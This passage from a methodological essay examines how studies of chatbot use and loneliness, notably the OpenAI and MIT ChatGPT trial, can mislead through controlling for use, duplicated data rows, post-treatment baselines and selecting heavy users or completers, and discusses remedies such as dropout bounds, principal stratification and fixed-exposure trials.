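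If the slope of 0.106 were the effect of use on dependence, the engaging voice's extra minutes should have raised dependence by about 0.07 points. Instead, dependence in that group was about 0.04 points lower than with text. The published −0.114 is the gap between the expected and observed differences. The voice may have protected people from the harm of the extra minutes. Or the extra minutes may have done no harm, and the slope only shows that people prone to dependence use the chatbot more. The regression would give −0.114 in either case, but that number is a benefit of the voice only under the first explanation.

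Someone who wants the direct effect could still prefer the published column if they believe the controls include everything that affects both use and the outcome. Each regression controls for an earlier score on the same outcome, which helps, but it omits anything that happened during the month and most of what the researchers knew about people beforehand.

The control also affected the comparison between conversation tasks. People who could talk about anything used the chatbot for about 0.84 minutes a day longer than people with personal prompts, and about 1.05 minutes longer than people with non-personal ones. Controlling for use makes the personal prompts look less helpful than they were. Without the control, their coefficient for dependence, compared with open-ended conversation, changes from the published −0.058 to about −0.09, and their coefficient for problematic use changes from −0.030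 to about −0.04. The apparent increase in loneliness shrinks from 0.032 to about 0.02.

### Five rows per person

The control may not be the main reason the March version reported significant effects. That version's main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Residual degrees of freedom should equal the number of rows of data minus the number of coefficients, which is 972 for 981 people and nine coefficients. With nine coefficients, 4,896 degrees of freedom would require 4,905 rows, exactly five times 981.

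A misprint could explain this, but the other figures in the table fit 4,896. The regression for loneliness has eight predictors and an $R^2$ of 0.749, so its $F$ statistic should be

$$F = \frac{0.749/8}{(1-0.749)/4896} \approx 1{,}826,$$

which is what the table reports. With 972 degrees of freedom it would be about 363.

The five rows per person seem more likely to be copies of each person's final score than five weekly measurements, because the researchers measured dependence only four times and the regression for dependence also has 4,896 degrees of freedom. Copying a dataset five times leaves the coefficients unchanged but divides the standard errors by about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, because the software counts the copies as new people.

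Multiplying the engaging voice's standard errors by 2.24 raises them from 0.014 to 0.031 for loneliness and from 0.020 to 0.045 for dependence. Another regression in the March version, which adds dozens of personal characteristics and opinions of the chatbot, has standard errors of 0.03 and 0.05 for the same two coefficients, about what a regression with one row per person should give.

The next table divides each engaging-voice coefficient by its standard error. A ratio beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as statistically significant.

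| | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use | Socialising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −2.4 | −5.7 | −4.6 | +1.7 |
| Larger standard errors, use still included | −1.1 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Published standard errors, use left out | −0.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Larger standard errors, use left out | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Either change alone removes the significant result for loneliness. For dependence, neither is quite enough alone, but both together bring the ratio well below 2. So neither the standard errors nor the control can fully explain the March findings.

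The best evidence that the standard errors were responsible is a second model in the March version. This mixed-effects model uses everyone's weekly answers and accounts for the similarity between answers from the same person. It also controls for daily use, but shows no significant difference between modalities on any outcome. For the engaging voice, the coefficients are −0.02 for loneliness and −0.05 for dependence, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. Controlling for use was therefore not enough to produce a significant benefit.

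However, the mixed-effects model estimates the average difference between modalities over the whole study rather than the difference at the end. That average includes the first questionnaire, whose answers the model also uses as a control. If a difference grows steadily from zero, its average is half its final size. Halving the main regressions' estimates gives −0.017 for loneliness and −0.057 for dependence, very close to the mixed-effects estimates. The two models' estimates of the difference at equal use therefore seem consistent, and removing the control for use would shrink both.

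In the later abstract, Fang and colleagues don't explain why their findings changed or say whether the new analysis controls for use. The new result fits both the bottom row of the table and the mixed-effects model, so we can't tell from it which problem mattered more.

The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a modest one. Without controlling for use, and with the larger standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the engaging voice runs from about −0.07 to +0.05 for loneliness and from −0.13 to +0.05 for dependence. Both intervals include a benefit as large as the published one, as well as a small harm.

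For the conversation tasks, the two changes have opposite effects. With larger standard errors and use left out, the ratios for personal prompts compared with open-ended conversation are about −2 for both dependence and problematic use. These results are borderline significant and are among sixteen comparisons of modalities and tasks, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. But an analyst who kept use in the regression would have got ratios of −1.3 and −1.5 and probably disregarded them.

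### A baseline taken after a week

Two of the "initial" scores in these regressions come from after the trial began. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialising before people started, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1. They said they wanted these scores to reflect some use of the assigned chatbot.

This is understandable, since it's hard to say how much you depend on a chatbot you haven't used yet. But it makes both scores post-treatment variables. Including them in a regression removes most of whatever effect the modality had in the first week, and could also introduce collider bias. The researchers could have left the scores out and compared dependence at the end directly, or used the chatbot habits they had asked about before the trial as a baseline.

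The −0.04 for dependence is therefore not quite the total effect. Suppose that after a week, average dependence was $g$ points higher with the engaging voice than with text. Applying the identity again, this time to the week-1 score and its coefficient of 0.758, gives roughly

$$\text{total effect on dependence} \approx -0.04 + 0.76g.$$

The total effect after four weeks would be about zero if the engaging voice had raised dependence by just 0.05 points in the first week, and about −0.08 if it had lowered dependence by the same amount.

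The week-1 scores cause a smaller problem for the recalculation, which uses the raw difference in use between the groups in place of the adjusted difference. This works well only when all the other controls were measured before treatment. They were for loneliness and socialising, but not for dependence and problematic use, so for those two outcomes the right figure could be a little higher or lower than 0.70.

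The late baseline also affects a finding about vulnerable users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people who started with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. But their starting levels were measured after they had already used their assigned modality for a week. If the engaging voice caused a brief burst of enthusiasm, some people would have scored high after one week and lower after four, and this drop would have appeared in the regression as a benefit of the voice for dependent users.

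### How the researchers measured minutes

OpenAI could time voice conversations exactly but had no direct way to time typed ones. To measure everyone the same way, the researchers estimated all minutes of use from the timing of messages. If another message followed within a minute, they counted the time between the two messages. Otherwise, they counted 15 seconds.

Suppose someone reads a long answer and spends two minutes typing a reply. The estimate counts only 15 seconds. Someone speaking would probably have taken several short turns in those two minutes, and the estimate would have counted most of that time. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate use and may do so more for text. Undercounting could explain why the text group averaged 4.35 minutes, below the five minutes a day that the trial required, but so could missed days.

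Some of the extra use in the voice groups may therefore be an artefact. The recalculation still works, because the identity depends only on the minutes that went into the regression, even if those minutes are wrong. But if text is undercounted, the comparison at equal use is biased, because a typist with six recorded minutes spent longer with ChatGPT than a speaker with six recorded minutes. Since longer use goes with worse scores, this would make text look worse, even if there were good reasons to compare the groups at equal use.

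The researchers considered counting messages instead of estimating minutes, but they judged that message counts would differ even more between text and voice. People may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time when speaking.

### Did voice become worse with longer use?

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, described voice as better for wellbeing "when used briefly" and worse with prolonged daily use. This finding comes from regressions that let the difference between voice and text vary with minutes of use.

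In those regressions, only the neutral voice gets significantly worse relative to text as use increases. Its coefficient for problematic use is −0.027 at average use and rises by 0.028 for every extra standard deviation of use. On this measure, the neutral voice is therefore slightly better than text at the average of about five minutes a day, no different at about eight, and slightly worse at about eleven. It also does worse on socialising as use increases, by 0.055 points per standard deviation. The engaging voice's changes with use are close to zero on every outcome except socialising, where the change is −0.014, smaller in size than its standard error.

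The pattern for the neutral voice is also fragile. The $F$ statistics in this table again imply five rows per person. Multiplying the standard errors by 2.24 ($\sqrt{5}$) to account for this leaves coefficients about 1.4 times their standard errors for both problematic use and socialising. Collider bias could also contribute to the pattern, because heavy users of the neutral voice may be different kinds of people from heavy users of text.

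*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that voice users did better when controlling for usage duration, then adds in the same sentence that "this difference largely goes away when taking usage duration into account". Read literally, the two halves contradict each other. The second half probably refers to the regressions in which the difference varies with use, but a reader still can't tell from either half whether voice is better than text for people who use ChatGPT as they please.

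### People who used ChatGPT more did worse

In the later abstract, Fang and colleagues report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the March version, each extra standard deviation of use, about 2.7 minutes a day, went with 0.034 points more loneliness, 0.106 more dependence, 0.040 more problematic use and 0.054 less socialising. These associations are more robust than the voice findings. All four remain significant even with standard errors 2.24 times as large, because the estimates are still 2.5 to 5.3 times these larger standard errors in absolute size.

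These are still only associations, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum. Confounding and reverse causation are therefore possible, as in the surveys of companion users. The trial does have advantages over those surveys, because it recorded use instead of asking people about it and measured loneliness before they began.

The association with loneliness is the least certain of the four. In the regression with dozens of extra characteristics, it falls from 0.034 to 0.01 and is no longer significant, while the other three remain significant. But some of those characteristics, such as trust in the chatbot and seeing it as a friend, were measured by a questionnaire at the end of the trial. They could be consequences of using ChatGPT a lot, so 0.01 isn't necessarily more accurate than 0.034.

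OpenAI's summary calls the associations with extended use correlations and "not causal". In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people. One of her reasons is that the study didn't control for the amount of use as a main factor. The regressions all do control for it, so she presumably meant that the researchers assigned people to type or talk but didn't assign how long they would use the chatbot. The researchers would have had to assign that too to show what effect extra minutes have.

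### Would change scores have helped?

In a commentary published in May 2025, critics of the trial argued that its results don't support claims of harm, mainly because people who were already lonely or distressed may have used ChatGPT more. This objection is fair, since the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use. The right response is an experiment that randomises it, which the critics recommend.

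They also propose a statistical remedy. The March version predicts people's final scores while controlling for their initial ones, and the critics would rather predict the *change* in each person's score. They argue that the published approach cannot distinguish the effects of use from earlier distress. For loneliness, write $Y_0$ for the initial score, $Y_4$ for the final one and $M$ for use. Leaving out the other controls, the published regression is

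$$Y_4 = 0.877\,Y_0 + 0.034\,M + \text{remainder}.$$

Subtracting $Y_0$ from both sides gives the regression for change:

$$Y_4 - Y_0 = -0.123\,Y_0 + 0.034\,M + \text{remainder}.$$

Switching to change scores does not alter the coefficient on use, as long as the initial score stays in the regression.

The critics' own example shows why. They imagine a man whose total loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. Because he is still lonelier than most people at the end, they expect that if he used ChatGPT a lot, the regression would link his use to loneliness. But the regression compares his final score with the one it predicts for someone who started at 32. On the published coefficients, that prediction is about 30 for a woman of average age and use in the text and open-ended group, and almost the same for a man. His score of 22 is far below that, so if he was a heavy user, his data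 would shift the slope towards linking heavier use with less loneliness.

Change scores do give a different answer if the analyst drops the initial score. The slope on use becomes

$$0.034 - 0.123\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is how much lonelier people were at the start for each extra standard deviation of use. To bring this down to zero, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.28 points on the 1-to-4 scale. The published papers don't give $\delta$ for loneliness, but people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT only slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). If the link with loneliness were equally weak, $\delta$ would be about 0.07, and the slope would fall from 0.034 to about 0.025.

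*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* already reports the calculation with change scores for socialising. People who used ChatGPT more had larger declines in socialising, with a correlation of −0.217 (p < 0.001). Starting levels can't explain this. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more, but they tended to socialise slightly more by the end, which would, if anything, have weakened the correlation.

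None of this shows that use caused the decline. Change scores don't remove the effect of a breakup or anything else that happens during the trial, so they don't resolve the critics' worry about reverse causation.

They also suggest keeping the week of the study in the regressions. Everyone who finished has answers for the same weeks, so adding the week doesn't change the coefficient on average use. To see whether heavy users' scores got worse over time, an analyst would also have to let the effect of use vary by week, but this still wouldn't show why the scores changed.

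The critics' more useful suggestion is to compare personal conversation with non-personal conversation rather than open-ended conversation, in which people could talk about personal matters too. They don't mention that controlling for use also hardly changes the result of this comparison. People with personal and non-personal prompts used ChatGPT for almost the same time, about 0.2 minutes a day apart. For dependence, the difference in favour of personal prompts is −0.076 with the control and about −0.07 without it.

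The critics also point out that participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day and nobody averaged as much as 28. They doubt that so little use could make people lonelier or more dependent, and they call the reported effects too small to matter much in practice. The same doubts apply to any benefit from a few minutes of voice. The engaging voice's published effect on loneliness, −0.034 points, is smaller than the 0.05 they give as an example of a negligible effect.

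Yet their choice for the study's main takeaway is that people were less lonely at the end, "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot". Loneliness did fall, by about 0.02 points a week, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year or some other change could explain the drop. The claim about the engaging voice comes from the regressions that control for daily use. Even there, the neutral voice has the larger coefficient, −0.040 against −0.034. Without the control, the engaging voice's advantage over text is about 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

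## Studies of heavy users, completers and active users

Selecting people by how much they used a chatbot can bias a comparison in the same way as controlling for use, and leaving use out of the regression doesn't fix this. The results of the ChatGPT trial exclude most of the people who enrolled, many of whom quit or used ChatGPT too little to qualify. Other studies include only heavy users, or compare people who kept using a chatbot with people who stopped.

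### How grouping people by use can create an effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a plain chatbot and 1,000 to a more engaging one, and neither version has any effect on loneliness. Each group contains three kinds of people:

| Kind of person | People per version | Loneliness | Use of the plain version | Use of the engaging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heavy | 200 | 2.8 | Heavy | Heavy |
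| Heavy only with the engaging version | 200 | 2.4 | Light | Heavy |
| Never heavy | 600 | 2.0 | Light | Light |

Both groups average 2.24, so a comparison of everyone correctly shows no effect. Comparing heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users gives something else:

| | Plain version | Engaging version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2.8 (200 people) | 2.6 (400 people) | −0.2 |
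| Light users | 2.1 (800 people) | 2.0 (600 people) | −0.1 |
| Everyone | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |

The engaging version turned 200 light users into heavy users but changed nobody's loneliness. Those 200 are lonelier than the other light users and less lonely than the other heavy users, so moving them lowers average loneliness in both groups and makes the engaging version look better for both. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

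A regression that controls for heavy use combines the two wrong estimates into one of about −0.13. Montgomery and colleagues show that in a simple linear model, the collider bias from controlling for a yes-or-no variable is a weighted average of the biases in the two subgroups. Analysing only the heavy users is therefore no safer than controlling for use, and in this example it is worse. Such restrictions are also common, as researchers dropped people or split the sample using something the treatment could have affected in 19 of the 75 political science articles that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed.

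The direction of the bias depends on who becomes a heavy user. If the middle group were the loneliest, at 3.0, the engaging version would look 0.1 points worse among heavy users and 0.25 points better among light users. A researcher might then report that light use of the engaging version helps people and heavy use harms them, even though the version has no effect.

### People who finished the ChatGPT trial

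Fang and colleagues spread everyone who enrolled evenly across the trial's nine conditions. So all 1,558 people missing from the analysis dropped out, or the researchers excluded them, after assignment. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whether people prefer to confide in an AI or a person, and they give the number remaining at each stage:

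| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 2,539 | |
| Completed the first survey | 1,911 | 628 |
| Completed the four weeks | 1,394 | 517 |
| Included in the analysis | 981 | 413 |

The first 628 are the least worrying, because most of them probably left before their version of ChatGPT could affect them. The other 930 are almost half of the people who completed the first survey, and some of them may have left because of the version they got.

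Many of the exclusions depended directly on use. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing too many daily tasks (some of whom may never have started), 101 for sending too few messages or having too few sessions, and 12 for having no recorded use. They also excluded 29 people who had a voice version but typed instead, which could remove people only from the voice groups.

The ten-message minimum per session may have had the opposite effect. If people speak in short turns but type longer messages, a five-minute conversation is more likely to fall below ten messages when typed. The text group would then have lost more of its casual users. Since heavier users had worse scores, this could have made text look worse than voice.

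The final groups averaged 109 people and the smallest had 99, which suggests that each condition lost similar numbers. That is reassuring, but the conditions could still have lost different kinds of people, just as different kinds of people can produce the same average use.

Even without the control for use, the trial's regressions compare only participants who finished, so they don't quite estimate the effect of voice on everyone who enrolled. The difference among finishers estimates a causal effect only if the chatbot version hardly changed who finished.

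Other trials suggest that a chatbot's design could change this. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues) combined 11 randomised trials. Overall, people with a chatbot were about as likely to finish as people in the control groups. But where the reviewers rated the chatbot as highly responsive to emotions, the odds of finishing were about three times as high with the chatbot as without it (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 6.36). With less responsive chatbots, the odds ratio was 0.87. This comparison was exploratory, and the few trials in it differed in many other ways, so it doesn't show that emotional responsiveness made the difference.

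Some trials in the review lost many more people from the control group than from the chatbot group, and others did the reverse. The analysis of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot, included 44 of 49 people from the chatbot group and 32 of 49 from the control group. The analysis of MISHA, a Swiss chatbot, included 42 of 70 people from the chatbot group and 56 of 70 from the control group.

### Short conversations

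Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes telling either an AI or another participant about a recent emotional experience. They excluded anyone whose conversation contained fewer than three messages from either side. This removed 45 of the 596 people assigned to the AI (7.6%) and 124 of the 1,069 assigned to a human conversation (11.6%, counting both talkers and listeners).

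A stranger who hardly replies is giving poor emotional support, so excluding those conversations probably makes human support look better than it was. Excluding people who gave up on the AI probably makes its support look better too. It's hard to say which effect matters more. Shi and colleagues registered the exclusion rule in advance, so they couldn't choose one to suit their results, but that doesn't remove either bias.

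However, the researchers ran the right check by putting everyone who had talked to their assigned partner back into the analysis, and the results did not change substantially. Together with random assignment, this makes it reasonable to treat their comparison of AI and human support as causal.

### People who answered the closing survey

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people question their beliefs about a breakup. The trial had 121 people in the chatbot group and 133 in a control group that only answered questionnaires. At the end of the first session, people rated how likely they were to recommend the app, from 0 to 10. The average was 7.92 in the chatbot group and 5.80 in the control group.

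These ratings come only from people who completed the closing survey, 94 with the chatbot and 109 without. In the chatbot group, the survey came after a conversation of about 20 minutes, so anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to leave is missing from its average. Even if all 27 missing people in the chatbot group had given it a zero, its average would have been 6.15, still above the control group's 5.80, assuming that the control group's missing people would have answered like the rest. The ratings therefore support a causal claim, but a modest one, because the control group was rating an app that had only asked them questions.

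The same restriction applies to the trial's later results. A week after the session, the chatbot group's distress had fallen by 5.36 points more than the control group's. After about a month, the difference was 2.92 points. However, the researchers sent the one-month questionnaire only to people who completed the first day's closing survey, which Menzel and colleagues acknowledge favours more engaged participants.

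### Engaged and unengaged users of a wellness chatbot

In *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program*, Foran, Kubb and colleagues randomly assigned 1,345 American adults to a WhatsApp chatbot called Zenny or to a list of wellness websites. After a month, well-being had risen by 5.93 points on a 100-point scale with Zenny and 5.58 with the websites, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

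Among the people assigned to Zenny, those who chatted with it on more days improved more (standardised coefficient 0.109, p = 0.04). Foran and colleagues conclude that participation and engagement "played a crucial role in driving change".

This comparison of Zenny's most and least active users only describes who improved, and makes no use of the random assignment. People who keep up a daily exercise may be more motivated or have more free time, and might have improved just as much with the websites. People who start to feel better may find it easier to keep going. The control group presumably included equally diligent people, but there was no record of chatbot use to identify them.

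The association is also weak. Foran and colleagues had predicted that engagement would go with improvement, but when they tested six measures from the chatbot's records against three outcomes, only this one of the 18 associations had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one. People's own reports of how active they had been were more strongly related to improvement, but they gave those reports in the same survey as their final well-being scores, and someone who feels better may remember making more of an effort.

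### ChatGPT's power users

Some studies select heavy users and involve no random assignment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes a cohort of "power users" of the voice feature, chosen separately from the trial. The cohort included anyone who was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day, and OpenAI's researchers then followed their conversations. They compared the cohort with a random sample of voice users.

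The researchers surveyed 1,743 power users and 2,333 people from the comparison group. The two groups mostly gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Their conversations differed more. For example, automated classifiers found pet names in more than twice as large a share of power users' conversations as of the comparison group's.

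These findings describe heavy users, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or something else, such as a life event, changed people's conversations. Heavy use may lead people to see ChatGPT as a friend, or people who see it as a friend may use it more.

The way people joined the cohort also makes trends over time hard to interpret. Signs of emotional conversation stayed flat or declined for most power users and increased for a small group. But someone who reaches the top 1,000 on one day may be having an unusually bad week, and their conversations would probably become less emotional afterwards regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them.

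A randomised trial doesn't solve this problem if researchers pick out its heaviest users afterwards. In the ChatGPT trial, the heaviest-using tenth of participants came most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic. Some of them may have been like the middle group in the three-group example, who become heavy users only with the engaging version. The heaviest users of the text version would then be the wrong people to compare them with.

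### Analysing everyone, and grouping people by earlier use

The simplest remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants by the group they were assigned to, however much they used the chatbot. Researchers must keep collecting outcomes from people who stop using it, but someone who quits after three days can still fill in a loneliness questionnaire at the end of the month.

An intention-to-treat analysis can still be missing many people's answers. Foran and colleagues kept all 1,345 people in theirs, but only 576 (about 43%) completed the second questionnaire. They used a statistical model to account for the rest, assuming, roughly, that people who didn't answer had changed as much as similar people who did.

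To study heavy users, researchers can define them by their use before the trial. Suppose everyone in the three-group example had been using the plain version beforehand. With either version, the 200 people in each group who were already heavy users would average 2.8 and the other 800 would average 2.1, so both comparisons would correctly show no effect. But they wouldn't show what happens to people who become heavy users because of the engaging version, since those people look the same as other light users at the start.

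Experiments by Shi and colleagues show why it is useful to define subgroups in advance. The researchers asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them a partner. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation 1.09 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a person. Among people who had chosen a person, the difference was not significant. Because people chose before they were assigned a partner, each comparison is a small randomised experiment.

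### Principal stratification

Donald Rubin's idea of looking only at people whose use the version wouldn't change is part of a more general method, principal stratification, which he and Constantine Frangakis proposed in 2002. It groups people by how they would behave under both treatments instead of how they behaved under the one they got. Let $H(0)$ be 1 if someone would be a heavy user of the plain version and 0 otherwise, and let $H(1)$ be the same for the engaging version. The effect on people who would be heavy users of either is

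$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid H(0) = 1, H(1) = 1].$$

The assigned version can change whether someone is a heavy user, but not which of these groups they belong to, so comparing the versions within a group measures a causal effect. The three kinds of people in the example are such groups, called principal strata, and the effect is zero in each. A fourth group would contain people who are heavy users only of the plain version.

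If the fourth group is empty, the data limit what the effect could be, even though nobody can see which group most people belong to. Every heavy user of the plain version then belongs to the always-heavy group, but the 400 heavy users of the engaging version are a mixture. Because 20% of people are heavy users of the plain version and 40% are heavy users of the engaging one, a researcher can work out that half of those 400 are always heavy, but not which half.

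The always-heavy users could be the loneliest half, who average 2.8, or the least lonely half, who average 2.4, so the effect on them is between −0.4 and 0. The true effect is 0, but the data alone can't narrow the range. A researcher could narrow it by assuming, for example, that always-heavy users are at least as lonely as people who are heavy users only of the engaging version.

### Bounds for dropout

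The economist David Lee published a similar calculation in 2009 for a study of job training, where researchers can see wages only for people who have jobs. The same method works for a chatbot trial in which some people never answer the final survey. It then applies to the people who would answer the survey whichever version of the chatbot they got.

In the breakup trial, 79 of 121 people in the chatbot group (65.3%) completed the questionnaire a week later, compared with 92 of 133 in the control group (69.2%). Suppose the chatbot made some people less likely to answer and nobody more likely. Then everyone who answered in the chatbot group would also have answered in the control group, but the control group contains some extra people. Their share of its answers is

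$$1 - \frac{79/121}{92/133} \approx 0.056,$$

or about five of the 92 people. Lee's method removes that share from one end of the control group's scores and then from the other, to cover the two most extreme possibilities.

Distress fell by an average of 9.23 points among people who answered in the chatbot group and 3.68 in the control group, a difference of 5.55. If changes in the control group follow a bell curve with the published standard deviation of 6.58, removing the people who improved most lowers its average improvement to 2.89, and removing those who improved least raises it to 4.47. The benefit of the chatbot is then between

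$$9.23 - 4.47 \approx 4.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 9.23 - 2.89 \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

Uneven dropout of this kind can't explain the result. Both ends still have sampling error, with a standard error of around 1.3 points.

The narrow range depends on the assumption that the chatbot made nobody more likely to answer. This is questionable, since someone who liked the chatbot might be more willing to return for another survey. Without the assumption, the share of people who would answer whichever group they were in could be as low as $65.3 + 69.2 - 100 = 34.5\%$. Repeating the calculation with about half of the answers trimmed from each group gives a range from 6.8 points of harm to 17.9 points of benefit. These extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires assumptions about why people drop out.

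The analysis of the ChatGPT trial includes only 39% of the people who enrolled. When fewer than half of each group finish, there may be nobody who would have finished whichever version they were given, so the method gives no bounds without further assumptions.

### Why researchers still need to study heavy users

Still, the people at most risk may be heavy users, and a trial's average can easily miss them. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day, so its results are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Most power users triggered most of the classifiers in very few or none of their conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. A company that wants to offer help needs to find those few, and it can do that without knowing whether heavy use caused their problems.

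Fang and colleagues describe four patterns of use and wellbeing. One combines high loneliness and little socialising with heavy use, personal conversations and a tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. They note that they linked each feature to the outcomes separately, so the same person may not have all of them.

However, a warning sign can stop working when the chatbot changes. In the three-group example, a company that flags heavy users of the plain version flags 200 people, all from the loneliest group. After switching everyone to the engaging version, it flags 400, and only half are from that group. The average loneliness of heavy users falls from 2.8 to 2.6, which could look like progress even though nobody feels any different. The company would have to recheck its warning signs after each major release.

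Finding people at risk also doesn't show what would help them. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to spend time with other people. That might help, or it might feel like rejection to someone who is already isolated. A company could find out by first identifying heavy users and randomly assigning some of them to the more distant version. Heavy use would then be a pre-treatment variable, so comparing everyone assigned to that version with all the other heavy users would show its effect on heavy users.

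## Experiments that set the amount of use

When a trial randomises only the chatbot, participants decide how much to use it, and analysts have to make assumptions about why some used it more. Researchers can avoid many of those assumptions by fixing the amount of use or varying it at random.

### Giving everyone the same amount of time

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots from the start and end of each day's task and earned bonuses for doing it on five or more days a week. Both groups averaged about 6.6 days a week. Ten minutes was a minimum, so some people may have chatted longer.

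The chatbot group's greater wish for contact with others had disappeared by the last day. The trial found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, but this is weak evidence of no effect because only 155 people finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other. With groups that small, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.31 standard deviations, and the true difference would have to be about 0.45 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

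UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a similar trial with 296 first-term students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

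In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. About 95% of people returned for the follow-up, so a large lasting difference between the two kinds of conversation is unlikely. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

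When researchers randomly assign people to one of two chatbot versions and give everyone $m$ minutes, the difference in average outcomes estimates the controlled direct effect at that amount of use. Random assignment is enough here because participants don't choose $m$. A breakup can still make someone lonelier, but it can't also make them talk longer, so researchers don't have to measure it.

The word-game trial instead estimates the effect of ten minutes with Replika compared with ten minutes of games. If people would otherwise have spent that time with friends, both groups lost the same amount of time with them, so any harm from that loss cancels out of the comparison.

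A fixed-time trial can't show what happens when people choose how long to use a chatbot, because it doesn't measure how long they would have talked. In the worked example where the warmer version raises loneliness by 0.10 points only by adding two minutes of use a day, such a trial would find no effect.

Guingrich and Graziano followed up with participants four weeks after the trial ended. Of the 65 people from the chatbot group who replied, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for the word games. The assigned ten minutes a day was therefore probably more than most of the chatbot group would have chosen, while an enthusiast might have chosen an hour.

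Assigned use may also feel different from chosen use. Shi and colleagues found an advantage for the AI only among people who had asked for it, so an average over everyone assigned to an AI may misrepresent those who wanted it. Five minutes with the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a person. Assigned use can therefore make people want more, but a fixed schedule keeps them from acting on that.

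### What else can vary when minutes are equal

Two people who each spend ten minutes with Replika can see it differently, one as a gadget and the other as someone who understands them. Guingrich and Graziano measured how humanlike people found the chatbot (anthropomorphism) by asking whether it was conscious, could feel and seemed human. They then tested whether anthropomorphism explained why people who wanted company reported more impact on their social lives.

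In the chatbot group, people who wanted company more on day 1 saw Replika as more humanlike (coefficient 0.54), and people who saw it as more humanlike reported more impact (0.30). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, out of a total effect of 0.29.

This is not a share of the chatbot's effect, because the chain begins with how much people wanted company before the trial, and neither that nor how humanlike Replika seemed to them was randomised. "Impact" was people's own rating of how much the task had affected their social life, for better or worse. Seeing the word games as humanlike predicted reported impact about as strongly (0.31) as seeing Replika as humanlike did, which suggests that some people give stronger answers to every question. On the separate social health questionnaire, anthropomorphism did not significantly predict any outcome.

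Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing this idea, because they randomised how warm and humanlike their model was while keeping everyone on the same schedule. Compared with cold variants, warm ones made AI seem more conscious (by 11 points out of 100) and made the model seem less like a tool and more like a friend (by 14 points). Even so, emotional and social health hardly differed. If seeing a chatbot as human strongly affected most people's social health within a month, this trial should probably have detected it, though opposite effects on different people could have cancelled out.

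The advice trial also didn't control what people did after the conversation. At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being had improved by 0.11 more than the well-being of those who hadn't. But people who followed advice about their hobbies had a similar advantage over those who didn't (0.17). Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who were already ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better. Analyzing only those who followed the advice would mean selecting people by a post-treatment variable, even though everyone had the same 20 minutes with the chatbot.

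The evidence is firmer for the features that Luettgau and colleagues randomised. For example, they gave some versions of the chatbot the person's background details and questionnaire answers. In conversations of the same length, this raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with versions that lacked the details.

### Randomising exposure

Researchers have to randomise the amount of use to find out how it affects people. The "dose" in the title of Kirk and colleagues' paper is how strongly the model sought a relationship, not minutes of use. People found the second-strongest of the five settings the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the strongest put some of them off.

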